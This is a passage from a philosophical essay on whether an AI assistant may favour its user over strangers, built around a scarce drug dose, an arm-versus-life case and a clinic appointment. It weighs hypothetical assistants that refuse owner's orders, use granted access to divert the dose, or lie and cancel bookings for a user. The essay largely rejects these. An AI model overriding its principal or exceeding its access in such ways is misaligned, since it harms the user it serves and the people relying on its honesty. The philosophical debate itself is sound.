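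Part of Davis's argument does not work against a proxy. Her stranger must choose between two equal claims, but a proxy has one client. The falling man could have his own proxy, as both sides in a lawsuit can have lawyers, and then nobody would have inconsistent obligations.

But her remark about reasons still applies. The proxy will not die if the woman does, so we need to know how her request could change what the proxy may do to the man on the rope. When Ana lets a plumber into her flat, she waives her own right to keep him out, but the woman on the ledge can't waive the man's right not to be killed. If her request makes the killing permissible, it must do so in some other way, and I find it hard to see how a request alone could.

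David's messenger needs much less justification. The five have no right to the abandoned dose, so he doesn't infringe anyone's rights by picking it up. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, philosophers first proposed a prerogative to favour yourself to explain why people may decline to help others at great cost. Its extension to killing came later and is more controversial. So we could agree with Davis about the climbers and still let David send someone for the dose. The case is harder if the messenger finds the five already there, because taking the dose is then more like choosing who will die.

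### When the dose belongs to Ana

If Ana owns the dose, needs it, and tells her assistant to bring it to her, the assistant is in the courier's position. The defence depends on facts about Ana, so it doesn't matter whether the assistant cares about her or whether software can have permissions.

It does matter that the order really came from her. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, a position paper on how people hand authority to software, proposes making delegation authenticated and auditable. It would do this by adding credentials for AI agents to existing login standards and translating permissions given in ordinary language into precise limits. The families of the five could use the resulting record to find out whether Ana or the assistant had chosen to keep the dose, but not whether the choice was a good one.

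Now suppose that Ana is well and tells the assistant to send her dose to Ben. The drug is still hers and the assistant is still only delivering it, but she is no longer saving her own life. Whether she may do this depends on her relationship to Ben. If he is a close friend, Taurek and Parfit can both accept the order, for different reasons. If he is the mailman, Parfit would say that she ought to help the five. The assistant would then be helping her to act wrongly. Thompson's principle about accomplices also applies in this case, because it permits the assistant to help only if Ana may do what she is asking it to help with.

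Ana might also say, "You decide who gets it." The assistant would then have the right to give the dose to whomever it chose, but it would have no life of its own to save. If it chose Ana or Ben over the five, it couldn't reply that it was carrying out Ana's choice, and Parfit's objection would apply to it as it does to the bystander.

### If Ana is unconscious

If Ana has left no instruction, the assistant has to act without one or let all six people die. Bowen holds in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent* that defending someone requires her consent unless she is in no position to give it. Parry likewise compares an unconscious victim to an unconscious patient, whom doctors may treat unless she has left instructions not to. So the assistant may book a courier to Ana's flat without waiting for her to wake up.

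From that we know the assistant may act for her benefit, but not whether she would have wanted the benefit if it meant five people would die. Should the assistant assume she is selfish or generous?

The assistant could try to guess whether Ana would have given up the dose. Suppose it puts the chance at one in three. If the aim is to do what she would have chosen, it should bring her the dose. Someone who simply counts lives would send the dose to the clinic whatever the estimate, so the guess is useful only to someone who already thinks the decision is Ana's.

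If the decision is Ana's, it is better to start from what she has done than from a guess about her character. People give things away by doing something, such as signing a form or telling someone. Ana has done nothing like that, so the dose is still hers. We wouldn't empty a sleeping woman's bank account for charity because she seemed likely to approve, and taking Ana's only medicine calls for at least as much caution. So bringing her the dose doesn't presume that she is selfish.

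Evidence of what she wanted could change this, but it would have to be specific. If she wrote last year that the five should have the drug in exactly this situation, that is as good as an instruction. A record of monthly donations is much weaker evidence, because giving strangers money, or even blood, is not an offer to die for them.

Whether the assistant is itself favouring Ana depends on what it would do with someone else's drug. Suppose it were storing a dose for Ben, who needs it, while Ana was dying of the same illness. An assistant that goes by ownership would send the dose to Ben, while one that is partial to its user would send it to Ana. The two behave identically when Ana owns the dose, but only the assistant that goes by ownership can give the courier's defence.

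*Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation's filing to the US standards agency NIST, suggests binding an agent's permissions to the intent a human has declared. This would be a sensible safeguard against an assistant that invents authority for itself. But applied strictly to Ana, who declared nothing, it would leave the dose in storage while six people died. It would be better to ask her, when she stores the drug, what she wants done with it.

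### Orders the assistant thinks are wrong

Suppose Ana is awake and asks for her dose, but the assistant concludes that she ought to let the five have it. A human courier who objected to the delivery could pass the job to a colleague. Here nobody else can help, and the five would die even if the assistant refused. By refusing, it would let Ana die just to avoid helping with a choice it thinks is wrong.

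Sending the dose to the clinic would at least save five people. But the assistant would be using the access Ana gave it to take the dose she needs to survive, and she would have been safer without an assistant. Anyone who defends sending it has to defend the theft. They can't call it conscientious refusal, because refusing to take part in something doesn't give a person the right to control it.

The assistant could also talk to Ana. Taurek doubted he could give David any reason to think it better that the five should live. But Ana may not know the five exist, and telling her gives her a choice she didn't know she had. Pressing a frightened, dying woman to change her mind is harder to justify, particularly for a system she depends on to bring her the drug.

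Other orders are easier to refuse. If Ana is well and tells the assistant to pour the dose down the sink, she still owns it, but pouring it away helps nobody. Taurek's argument is about choosing between people who each stand to lose something. The assistant may decline, and Ana loses little if it does. It is less clear whether the assistant may refuse an order to send the dose to the mailman. It can remind her of the five and ask whether she is sure. If she is, refusing would let the mailman die along with the five, so I think the assistant should send the dose.

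Ana, who knows she is dying, might instead tell the assistant to send her dose to the five. Parry describes a man called Benny, who volunteers for a medical experiment that will shorten his life by a year but help to cure a disease he doesn't have. Sally locks him in his house for his own good. She accepts that he knows the experiment is bad for him, but she won't let him make the sacrifice. Parry thinks she plainly wrongs him, and argues that a competent person can forbid others to use his own good to justify what they do.

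An assistant that kept the dose for Ana against her orders would be doing what Sally did. It may check that she is lucid, that she sent the message and that nobody is forcing her. If all three are true, it should send the courier to the clinic. If it obeyed her when she asked for the dose but refused when she gave it away, it would be replacing her choice with its own preference that she survive.

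## Saving one person's arm while another person dies

Taurek's principle about taking another person's perspective covers losses of every size, and he tested it on a case that sets one person's arm against another's life. Bruno (B in Taurek's paper) can save his own arm or the life of Clara (C), a stranger, but not both. Many people would admire him for giving up the arm but wouldn't think he had to. Now suppose you make the choice instead, with nothing to lose either way and no special obligation to either of them. If you may do for Bruno whatever he may do for himself, you may save his arm and let Clara die.

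Taurek raised this case as an objection to his own view. His view is harder to accept here than in the drug case, because Clara would lose more than Bruno. We can find a reason to save her without adding lives together.

### Why Taurek accepts the result

Taurek replied that you would do nothing wrong by saving the arm. You and Bruno face the same choice between him keeping his arm while Clara dies and him losing it while she lives. If he may choose to keep his arm, you may choose to save it unless something about you requires you to choose otherwise, and Taurek couldn't see what that would be. He added that he would save the arm if he cared more about Bruno than about Clara.

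Taurek thought that some losses to Bruno would be too small to justify letting Clara die, and he would save her if the gap between the two losses were wide enough. But he thought that Bruno ought to prefer her rescue in those cases too, so a bystander has to put Clara first only when Bruno has to. Taurek knew that people disagree about how wide the gap must be. He didn't think anyone else should give up an arm to save his life, and he admitted that he could not reconcile this with the attitude of people who think they should.

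He also suspected that many objectors more than half believe they ought to give up an arm for a stranger. They doubt they could do it, so they don't like to demand it of anyone else. When they imagine themselves as bystanders, their own arms are safe, so they find it easy to insist on saving Clara. If so, they don't really disagree with his principle, since they think Bruno, too, should save her.

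Taurek's suspicion about people's motives may be true of some people, but it is no objection to those who sincerely believe that Bruno may keep his arm and that a bystander must save Clara. They can explain the difference simply, because Bruno would lose an arm and the bystander wouldn't.

### Parfit's three claims

Parfit began his reply with this case, because he thought it showed how much Taurek's view commits him to. He set out three claims, which come to this:

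- (A) When we can save one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, and neither would cost us anything, we ought to save the life.
- (B) We don't have to save the stranger's life if it would cost us our own arm.
- (C) It makes no difference to whether we ought to save the life that we would lose nothing in one case and our own arm in the other.

According to (B), we have no duty to save the life if we would lose an arm by doing so. If (C) is also true, we have no duty to save it even if we would lose nothing. But according to (A), we do have a duty if we would lose nothing, so the three claims can't all be true.

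As with Taurek's claims about David, we need to give up only one. Taurek gives up (A). Parfit expected most of the sterner utilitarians to give up (B) and tell Bruno to sacrifice his arm. Parfit himself gave up (C). He argued that we should reject (A) only if we find both of the other claims more plausible. He thought few people would choose (C) over (A) without some further argument, and he found no such argument in Taurek.

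Taurek can agree that it matters how much someone loses when we save a life. In both (A) and (B), someone loses an arm if we save the life. He denies only that it matters whose arm it is. Parfit thought Taurek's view had even stranger results. If you may spare yourself a minor pain rather than relieve a stranger's agony, then on Taurek's view a bystander may spare one stranger a minor pain and leave another in agony.

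Taurek could reply that a minor pain is small enough that the sufferer himself should accept it to spare someone else a greater loss. But then, whenever Taurek wants to require a bystander to help the person with more to lose, he must also require the other person to accept the resulting loss. Parfit's view avoids this, because it can demand a great deal of bystanders and much less of Bruno.

Parfit also considered tossing a coin to decide whether to save Clara's life or Bruno's arm. He granted that this would achieve something by giving Bruno a chance, but he thought the risk of Clara dying outweighed that benefit.

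### Scheffler's prerogative

If Bruno may give his own arm extra weight, Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) offers a rough limit on how much. The form of consequentialism he discussed requires everyone always to bring about the best overall outcome, judged impartially. Scheffler added an agent-centred prerogative, which lets each person count his own interests for more than other people's, up to some fixed proportion.

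His original wording was hard to follow. Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, restated the idea with a multiplier, M, and Scheffler later used the same letter. An agent may favour his own interest if:

M × the agent's own loss ≥ the total loss to others

The agent's own loss is what he would give up by doing what is best overall, and the loss to others is what they would suffer if he didn't. If M is 1, he has to weigh everyone equally, and if M has no limit, he may do whatever suits him. He may also ignore M and do what is best overall, so Bruno may give up his arm.

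Scheffler warned that the formula's mathematical precision is artificial, but invented units can show how it works. In this example, a death counts as 100 and the loss of an arm as 20.

| What the agent saves | What others lose | Own loss | Total loss to others | Smallest M | Smallest M if we compare with one other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His life | Five lives | 100 | 500 | 5 | 1 |
| His arm | One life | 20 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
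| His arm | Five lives | 20 | 500 | 25 | 5 |

Suppose Ana may keep her dose when she needs it to live and five strangers will die without it. M must then be at least 5, so she may also save her own arm rather than one stranger's life. For her to keep the dose when she would lose only an arm and the five would still die, M must be at least 25. But then she may also save her own life rather than the lives of twenty-five strangers.

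These results depend on the units and on using one multiplier for every loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative in which M rises with the agent's loss. You might have to put up with a headache if others would gain five times as much as you lose, but not have to give up your legs or your life unless they would gain twenty or thirty times as much. On this kind of view, Ana could keep her life rather than save five others, and still have to give up an arm to save one.

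The formula also leaves out who owns the dose, which mattered to Taurek. It counts Ana's loss as 100 and the strangers' as 500 whether she bought the drug or found it.

### Adding up losses

Taurek would also object to the fourth column of the table, because it adds up the losses of different people. He imagined asking you to suffer considerable pain so that he could avoid a lesser one. You would have no reason to agree, and he thought it would be cowardly of him to ask. If a crowd joined him, each facing a lesser pain than yours, none of them could give you a better reason than he had, because nobody would suffer their combined pain. So he would compare your loss with the loss of any one other person, as in the last column.

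Compared in this way, Ana's life needs no extra weight against five others, because no stranger would lose more than she would. An arm does need extra weight, which makes it a harder case for Taurek than the drug, but it needs the same amount whether one stranger would die or five. Most people would probably think that letting five people die to save an arm is much worse than letting one die.

Parfit replied that we already understand sums of suffering within one life. Someone could sensibly decide that fifty mild headaches would be worse for him than one migraine. If fifty people each have one such headache, the total suffering is about the same as if one person had all fifty, even though nobody feels all of it. Scheffler made a similar point about an argument Taurek's article suggested to him. It is better for five people to die of smallpox than for a million to, and we can believe this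 without imagining someone who dies a million times.

These replies show that it makes sense to add up losses. They don't show that we should always prevent the larger total, and Parfit left room for the view that we should relieve one person's agony rather than any number of minor pains. But this doesn't help Taurek with Bruno and Clara, because each side has only one loss and Clara's is larger.

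### Kagan's objection

The formula depends only on the size of the losses, not on whether the agent causes them. Kagan objected that it would therefore let people harm others for their own benefit. Most of us think we don't have to spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But if M is large enough to let us keep the money, it is also large enough to let someone kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Similarly, an M of 5 lets Bruno keep his arm while Clara dies, and it also seems to let him kill her if that is the only way to keep it.

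Scheffler answered in an essay he added to the revised edition of his book. He argued that the two losses of $10,000 aren't equal. Giving up money you have tends to hurt more than doing without money you never had, and the murderer's inheritance comes with fear, shame and the risk of prison. So the nephew loses much less by sparing his uncle than a donor loses by giving away $10,000. Scheffler added that a world where people routinely killed for gain would be far worse than one where they routinely kept their savings.

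These points make the objection apply to fewer cases, but they don't remove it. If Bruno feels no guilt and nobody will catch him, killing Clara may be almost as good for him as letting her die. And one killing doesn't create a general practice, as Scheffler recognised when he noted that the formula applies to acts one at a time.

Scheffler therefore also defended a "no-harm" version of the prerogative. People may give their own interests extra weight, but they may not harm anyone in pursuing them unless the harm produces the best outcome overall. On this version, Bruno may let Clara die to keep his arm, but he may not kill her to keep it. Scheffler thought similar arguments would cover lies and theft.

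Defenders of the no-harm version must explain why Bruno's arm should count against a duty to rescue but not against a duty not to kill. Scheffler suggested that prohibitions on harming are easier to teach and obey than requirements to prevent harm, and that they fit our ordinary ideas of responsibility. He accepted that some readers would want a better reason. Still, the no-harm version is much closer to what most people believe, and anyone using the formula has good reason to prefer it.

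### Whose multiplier should an assistant use?

An AI assistant will rarely have to choose between saving an arm and saving a life. More often, its user would save some money or an afternoon, while someone else would lose something more important. Scheffler's point that losses are not only financial matters here, because $50 that Ana wouldn't miss might be a week's groceries for someone else. We also need to know whose loss to multiply before we can compare the losses.

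If the assistant counts as the agent and has nothing to lose, its loss is zero. Zero multiplied by any M is zero, so under the formula the assistant may never favour Ana over someone who would lose more.

A human helper who is close to Ana may have more freedom. Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, suggests that you might be permitted to give yourself one unit of happiness, or a long-term friend two, instead of giving a stranger five. That is a multiplier of 5 for yourself and 2.5 for your friend. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a friend could have a smaller M than the person he helps. An assistant could claim the smaller M only if it had a tie to Ana that justified it.

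So we could give the assistant Ana's multiplier, a friend's smaller one, or none. Suppose it is Friday afternoon and the local clinic has one urgent appointment left. Ana has an ear infection, and waiting until Monday would mean a weekend of pain, which we count as 1 unit. This morning she told her assistant to book the earliest appointment. The assistant also reads her building's group chat, where a neighbour she has never met has just written that he is trying to get the same appointment for an eye infection. If he waits, he will also have a weekend of pain, and a one in ten chance of losing the sight in that eye. If losing that sight would be as bad as losing an arm, the risk adds 2 units, so his expected loss is 3 units.

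Ana needs a multiplier M of at least 3 to take the appointment. Her own multiplier is 5, which is enough, but a friend's is 2.5, which is too low. An assistant that weighed the two patients equally would leave the appointment for the neighbour.

If Ana has read the message and still wants the appointment, her multiplier is the right one to use, provided someone else can act on her permission. She might be wrong to insist, especially if M should be smaller for small losses. But the assistant would be carrying out her decision rather than making its own.

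If she hasn't read the message, the assistant should show it to her. If she doesn't answer and the appointment will be gone in a minute, the assistant shouldn't automatically use her multiplier, M, just because it works for her. M is the most weight she may give to her own interests, and she may want to give them less. Plenty of people would let a stranger with an eye infection go first. An assistant that always multiplied by 5 would give its user's interests the maximum permitted weight even when the user would rather give way.

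Unlike the dose in her storage, the appointment does not belong to Ana, so the assistant takes nothing from her by leaving it. If she has not decided what to do, the assistant should weigh her pain against the neighbour's risk impartially and let him have the appointment.

An assistant that weighed everyone equally would usually still be useful to its user. Some consequentialists argue that people usually do the most good by focusing on the people they know best, because they know much less about what strangers need. Ana's assistant knows about her ear and usually knows nothing about the other people who want an appointment. It has no reason to think the next caller is sicker, so it can book without looking for someone who needs the appointment more. It has to hold back only when it learns that a particular person has more to lose, as it did from the group chat.

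How the assistant gets the appointment also matters. It could falsely tell the receptionist that Ana might lose an eye, or cancel the neighbour's booking if he had booked first. Ana would still avoid a loss of 1 and the neighbour would still suffer a loss of 3, so the original formula with an M of 5 would seem to allow either. The no-harm version, extended to cover lies and theft, rules out both, even if Ana asks for them.

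## An assistant trained to favour its user

Suppose nobody owns the abandoned dose, so Ana's assistant can get it for her without lying or stealing. Ana is unconscious and has left no instructions. The assistant sends the dose to her flat instead of to the five people at the clinic, because its developer trained it to put its user first.

The assistant decided on its own to favour Ana, who doesn't own this dose and hasn't asked for it, so it can't use the courier's defence.

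The assistant needs a permission to favour its user only if Taurek was wrong about strangers. If he was right, nobody has a duty to save the five, so the assistant has no such duty to be released from. Taurek might find its choice arbitrary, but he couldn't say that it owed the five the dose. On Parfit's view, which most people share, a passer-by who found the dose would have to take it to the clinic. On that view, the assistant may do otherwise only if it has some stake or tie that the passer-by lacks.

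### Interests, preferences and projects

Stroud (2010), in *Permissible Partiality, Projects, and Plural Agency*, asked what could give people a permission like this. She set aside permissions that follow from obligations. Parents who must feed their children are allowed to feed them, but that doesn't explain why you may spend an evening consoling a friend when other people are much worse off. She considered four things that morality might have to leave room for, beginning with the agent's own interests.

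Scheffler's multiplier protects those interests, but the assistant has none for it to multiply. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, reaches a similar conclusion about machines far more sophisticated than today's. She imagines an AI system that understands moral reasons and acts on them but has no conscious experience. She assumes that we can wrong only conscious beings, so we would have no obligations to the system, though it would have obligations to us. It would have to sacrifice itself to spare a human even a minor violation of rights, unless other people's interests weighed against the sacrifice. Semler finds it implausible that such a system would have a prerogative to favour itself.

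She notes that some philosophers think a being could have moral status without consciousness. If they are right, the assistant might have interests after all, but we would still have to show that Ana's death harms those interests. The assistant may lose nothing if the company can assign it to a new user the next morning.

Stroud next considered giving extra weight to people related to the agent in certain ways, such as siblings or fellow citizens. She found it odd to think that a relation alone could justify this. If you don't care about your sister at all, why should you be free to favour her over people who need your help more? Being someone's user is a much thinner relation than being someone's sister, so it is a poor candidate for justifying favouritism without any caring.

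Stroud argues against extending the permission to whatever the agent cares about, using the example of Jerry, a baseball fan who wants the Red Sox to win the pennant more than he wants anything else. Jerry has nothing to do with the team, and it is hard to believe that the strength of his wish permits him to give benefits to the Red Sox while other people have far more urgent needs. Similarly, even if the assistant cares about Ana a great deal, the strength of its preference doesn't settle whether it may favour her.

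Stroud preferred to rely on projects, which people devote time and energy to and don't just hope for. Two people may both want the same party to win an election, but only the one who spends her weekends mobilising voters has made it her project. Stroud argued, roughly, that moral demands are directed at agents, and that agents necessarily have projects. Having a project means giving it more of your energy than other things that may be just as worthwhile. A moral rule against ever doing this would be a rule against being an agent, so morality must allow agents to give their own projects some extra weight.

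This argument is the most promising one for a machine because it doesn't mention feelings or well-being. The assistant may well spend all its working time on Ana. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a matter of degree. They say even a robotic vacuum cleaner has a little, because it learns a map of the room and starts up when the floor is dusty. By that standard the assistant is certainly an agent. But a vacuum cleaner also directs its energy at something, removing dust, and nobody thinks morality has to leave room for that.

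So a project must involve more than directed effort. It must probably also be something a person has adopted and can give up. Chai and Railton observe that, for now, people mostly set the goals of AI agents, and the agents work out only the sub-goals and plans. They add that agency does not require this, since humans and other natural agents revise their final goals too. A future assistant might therefore have projects in this fuller sense, but looking after Ana would be one of them only if the assistant could give it up.

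### The man who saves his wife

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that some projects give a person's life its meaning, so a morality that makes us set these projects aside attacks our integrity. One of his examples is a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. His wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she is his wife. If he also thinks that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this, Williams says, he has had "one thought too many".

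Grau (2010) asks in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'* whether Williams's objection applies to machines. He discusses the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot rescues a detective who has a 45% chance of survival and leaves a girl who has an 11% chance. The detective thinks a human would have known to save the girl. Grau finds the objection powerful for people but thinks it carries little weight for machines, because their makers largely decide whether they have commitments that conflict with impartial morality. He adds that it may be wrong to give a machine a self like ours and burden it with commitments that morality will require it to override.

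So the company can't train the assistant to be devoted to Ana and then argue that it would be cruel to make it save the five. The company should have considered any such cruelty before creating the devotion.

Grau didn't conclude that robots should simply do whatever produces the most happiness. The people they affect have rights, and a robot that killed one patient for his organs to save five others would violate those rights however we designed it. Ana also has a right to her own medicine, but not to the abandoned dose.

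### Does Ana have a relationship with her assistant?

According to Lange, some philosophers think personal relationships justify partiality because they are valuable. Others think the other person's value is the reason for partiality, and the relationship explains only why it is a reason for you in particular. On either view, the assistant would need a relationship with Ana to justify favouring her. Setiya's account of love doesn't require a relationship, but it applies to the five as much as to her.

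Symons and Sanwoolu, in *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*, argue that AI companions can't have the right kind of relationship. They discuss obligations, but a permission to favour someone based on the same relationships would have the same problem. Suppose a girl leaves her lunch at home, and her father brings it to school and gives it to her instead of dividing it among all the children who have no lunch. Symons and Sanwoolu think that some favouritism of this sort is part of being a parent, and that removing it completely would remove the relationship.

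Symons and Sanwoolu also argue that love is valuable partly because a human lover gives up other possible relationships. Samantha, the AI system a man falls in love with in the film *Her*, gives up nothing, because it can talk with thousands of other people at the same time. Symons and Sanwoolu consider building limits into an AI companion, such as a cap on its close relationships or a store of emotional energy that runs down. But they argue that this wouldn't be enough, because the companion would also have to judge how far its favouritism should go. Parents, for example, may want their child to get into a good college but be unwilling to bribe anyone.

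Built-in limits have another problem in the dose case. A father who spends his evening with his daughter gives her his own time, but the assistant gives Ana nothing of its own when it sends her the dose, however few users it has. The five others bear the whole loss, and they might even use the same product. Symons and Sanwoolu imagine a system called Parentbot that treats every user as its favourite. If six copies of it each tried to get the same dose for their own user, the dose would go to the user with the fastest copy.

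Their other main argument is less convincing. Symons and Sanwoolu infer that because developers train AI systems to improve a single number, the systems must measure every kind of value on one scale. People don't seem to do this. Someone who has promised to feed a friend's cat can wonder whether to skip one meal to see a favourite comedian, without first converting the promise and the show into the same units. But we can't infer how a system compares things from how it was trained. Natural selection also favoured roughly one thing, leaving descendants, and it produced people who care about other things too, such as a friend's cat.

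Semler doubts that we could be friends with a machine that feels nothing, even if it were a genuine moral agent. She compares such a machine to Bert, who acts as if he loves Ernie but doesn't care about him. Ernie's feelings are real, but once he learns the truth, he should stop thinking that the relationship was real too. Semler says much the same about people who love their Replika chatbots, although she accepts that the chatbots may do them good. A relationship with a machine that feels nothing would also be unequal, since the machine would owe us things and we would owe it nothing. She thinks this limits the kind of relationship we could have but doesn't rule out every kind, since adults and children also have different obligations to each other.

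She does think that we could trust and rely on an artificial moral agent, but that does not seem enough to justify its favouring a user. People trust and rely on their accountants. If an accountant found an abandoned dose and one of the six people who needed it was a client, that would hardly be a reason to let the other five die. An accountant who had grown fond of the client would have a better case, but only because of the fondness.

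Semler (2025), in her thesis *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, also argues that we sometimes have reason to prefer a conscious decision-maker to an equally competent one without consciousness. She contrasts a mechanic with a military commander. The mechanic has to decide whether to move a customer up the queue because her cat is sick, and a machine could make that decision. The commander has to decide whether to send a soldier on an operation that may kill her. Semler thinks a human should make this decision, partly because soldiers and commanders need to feel solidarity with each other, and partly because a commander who decides wrongly should feel bad about it, and reprogramming a machine is no substitute for that feeling.

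Choosing between Ana and the five is more like the commander's decision. A friend who saved Ana would have to live with the five deaths, and the strangers' families might find the friend's choice easier to forgive than one that troubled nobody. This is a reason to want a human to choose, but it doesn't tell us whom the human should save.

### Planning a wedding together

Stroud thinks that partiality to friends has less to do with giving them benefits than with doing things with them. For example, she practises the piano with her daughter and works out with her colleagues which courses to offer. If people are morally allowed to give weight to their own projects, they should also be allowed to give weight to shared projects, and so in some ways to the people they share them with.

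Ana and her assistant might seem to share many projects, such as organising her sister's wedding, which they are halfway through. The planning will stop if Ana dies, so perhaps the assistant may save her for the sake of that project. But Stroud points out that such a permission covers the project and not the person's interests in general. If the cellist in a quintet can't afford a new bow, another member might be allowed to buy it with money that would otherwise go to famine relief. She wouldn't have that reason to help if the cellist needed money for something unrelated to the quintet.

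On this account, the assistant could put Ana first while her wedding plans were unfinished, but not a week later, after it had paid the last caterer. It seems strange for her life to depend on that. And unfinished wedding plans don't weigh much against five lives, even if we give them extra weight.

It is also doubtful that the assistant shares the project. If the cellist left, the other players could look for a replacement, because they have their own reasons to play Schumann. But if Ana handed the planning to her sister, the assistant would have no reason to go on with it, because it was only helping Ana with her project.

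### A preference that somebody else chose

An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2025) compares a chatbot's bias to a setting on a car or a microwave. The company set the assistant to prefer Ana and could have set it to prefer somebody else.

But people don't choose the causes of their attachments either. Children don't pick their parents, so some philosophers object to the idea that adult children owe them special duties. Lange describes one reply, which is to accept that some ties bind people who never agreed to them. Suppose also that Ana's mother arranged for her to meet Ben when they were six, because she wanted her daughter to have a sensible friend. Thirty years later, Ana and Ben are no less friends because her mother arranged the meeting, and Ana may still save him.

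So it is more useful to ask what the assistant's preference is for than where it came from, since its origin doesn't settle the matter. Suppose Ana cancels her subscription and the company gives the same assistant to Carl. If the assistant puts Carl first from the next morning, its preference was always for whoever held the account rather than for Ana herself.

A developer could tie the preference more closely to a particular person. In the mechanism that *Love for Believable AI* describes, a user's priority depends on a stored history of conversation:

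priority = trust × (1 − e^(−d/12))

Here *d* is the number of turns the user has taken in conversation, and trust is a score between 0 and 1. A user with a trust score of 0.8 after 40 turns gets a priority of about 0.77, while a newcomer with a score of 0.1 after 4 turns gets about 0.03. Trust rises by at most 0.04 a turn. It rises faster for users who write longer messages, up to a limit, and who mention things from earlier conversations. So the system would favour Ana in particular, but largely because she talks to it a lot. The paper does not claim that the system has an inner life.

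A later system might have a better case if it were conscious, decided for itself whether to stay with Ana, and would suffer if she died. It would then have a stake that the passer-by lacks, and denying it a permission that we would give a human friend would be hard to justify. Rejecting its attachment only because someone designed it would be like rejecting Ana's friendship with Ben because her mother arranged it.

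This wouldn't help the company much. If building grief into its products could make it permissible for its assistant to favour customers, the company could put them ahead of any number of strangers by increasing the grief. The assistant might then do nothing wrong in saving Ana, but the company would still have done wrong by building it that way.

### What the company may build

An agent may be permitted to favour someone even if its makers should not have made it partial. Suppose two parents raise their son to care about nobody outside the family. They have probably wronged him and the neighbours. But if he later has to choose between saving his sister and saving five strangers, he may still be permitted to save his sister, because he loves her. Conversely, an assistant that feels nothing has no permission of its own to favour anyone, but its makers may have good reasons to build it to spend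 its time on one person's errands.

If today's assistants have no such permission, the companies that sell them must defend the preference themselves. We let people favour their friends partly because a life without favourites would be bad for them. Nobody has to lead that life if a company builds an impartial assistant, so the company needs a different reason to justify the preference to the five.

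The company might appeal to the assistant's role. Earp, Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, hold that the right design for a social AI depends on the role it is meant to fill, since different norms govern teachers, neighbours and employees. Perhaps an assistant sold as a loyal friend should behave like one. But giving an assistant the role of a friend doesn't by itself permit it to do everything a friend may do. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) rejects "single-minded loyalty" as a goal and recommends agents that promote a wider range of interests.

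The company could also reply that the five are no worse off, because without the assistant nobody would have found the dose and all six people would have died. But Parfit's heroic rescuer, who was free to save nobody, still needed a reason to save one stranger when the same sacrifice would have saved five. The company has a similar choice between two assistants, either of which would have found the dose, so it would have to show that the impartial one costs it much more.

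Perhaps nobody would buy an assistant that gave away its user's own medicine or cancelled her dinner reservation for someone hungrier. But the company can sell one that works for Ana in nearly everything, and is impartial about unclaimed things only when it learns that other people need them more and she hasn't said what she wants. Cases as stark as the dose are so rare that few customers would ever notice its impartiality.

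*Love for Believable AI* offers one way to draw the line, which is to have users compete only for extras, such as longer replies and unprompted messages, above a guaranteed minimum. That minimum protects other users, but a company could adopt a similar one for third parties. The assistant could then favour Ana only when handing out extras, and the dose isn't an extra for any of the six.

Outsiders have a further complaint, which Lange calls the distributive objection. Two people in a close relationship already benefit from it. If each must also put the other first, they benefit again, at the expense of a third person who has no such relationship. One answer is that friends owe each other more without owing outsiders any less. But when there is only one dose, this answer does little for the outsiders, because giving the dose to a friend leaves none for them. The five could also object that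 Ana has an assistant to favour her because she paid for a subscription.

Some philosophers would object to letting a machine make the choice. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision. Semler thinks we shouldn't delegate high-stakes moral decisions to today's AI systems, because they produce mere behaviour where there should be a moral action. In the dose case, no human can take over that night, but people made a decision earlier when they trained the assistant to put its user first, and the families of the five can ask them to defend it.

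### Obligations but no permissions

The company could give the assistant obligations but no permissions of its own. The assistant could still carry out Ana's choices, because the permission would be hers. Whenever it had to choose for itself, it would do whatever it had most moral reason to do. Lange mentions philosophers, including W. D. Ross and H. A. Prichard, who thought that humans also have only obligations. Most people find that too strict because they want some freedom to live their own lives, but the assistant has no life of its own for that freedom to protect.

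Lange reports another account, on which people have options because they can rank outcomes either impartially or from their own point of view, and neither ranking overrides the other. That explanation doesn't apply to the assistant either, unless it has its own point of view.

Replacing an assistant's permissions with obligations could make it more partial, depending on what its work obliges it to do. Suppose working for Ana gave it an obligation to save her that outweighed its duty to the five. Saving the five would then be wrong, whereas an assistant merely permitted to favour Ana could permissibly save them.

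Ties raise a different problem. Suppose two strangers each need the whole dose. The assistant should save one of them, but it can't be obliged to save either one in particular. So it may save either, and it seems to have a permission after all, though it still needs some way to choose. Defenders of the view can accept this permission, because the permissions Stroud was looking for let people do less than morality would otherwise demand, and someone who chooses between two equal claims isn't doing less.

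Now suppose that one of the two is Ana. Taurek would save David rather than one stranger because he cared more about him, and the company could likewise let the assistant break ties in its user's favour. No more people would die as a result, but the stranger would lose the even chance that a coin toss would give him. Over a hundred such ties, the assistant would save a hundred users, instead of about fifty users and fifty strangers. People who couldn't afford an assistant would lose every time. It is hard to see how the company could justify this to them except by saying that its users had paid, so the assistant should toss the coin. If Ana were awake and asked for the dose, the assistant might be able to act on her permission instead.

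Some choices aren't exactly tied, even though neither option is better. For example, an assistant might be able to save either one stranger's sight or another's hearing. If we can't say which matters more, learning that the second stranger would also avoid a cold won't settle the choice, though even a small advantage like that would break an exact tie. Tossing a coin is still fair here, but an assistant that leans towards its user may favour her whenever the comparison is difficult.

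Taurek would also toss a coin between Ana and the five. A coin toss leads to three expected deaths, whereas always saving the five leads to one death and always saving Ana leads to five. An assistant without permissions of its own could toss the coin or save the five, depending on what its developers think it owes the larger group. The developers have to decide this before philosophers agree, because they must train the assistant to send the courier somewhere.

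## Contracts, patients and soldiers: commitments made in advance

An assistant with no permission to favour Ana may still have a duty to her, just as a hired helper has a duty to the person he works for, regardless of his feelings about them. If working for Ana creates such a duty, the company has to show that somebody made her a commitment, rather than that its assistant loves her, and that the commitment extends to a dose that five other people need.

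### Why a preference can't cancel a contract

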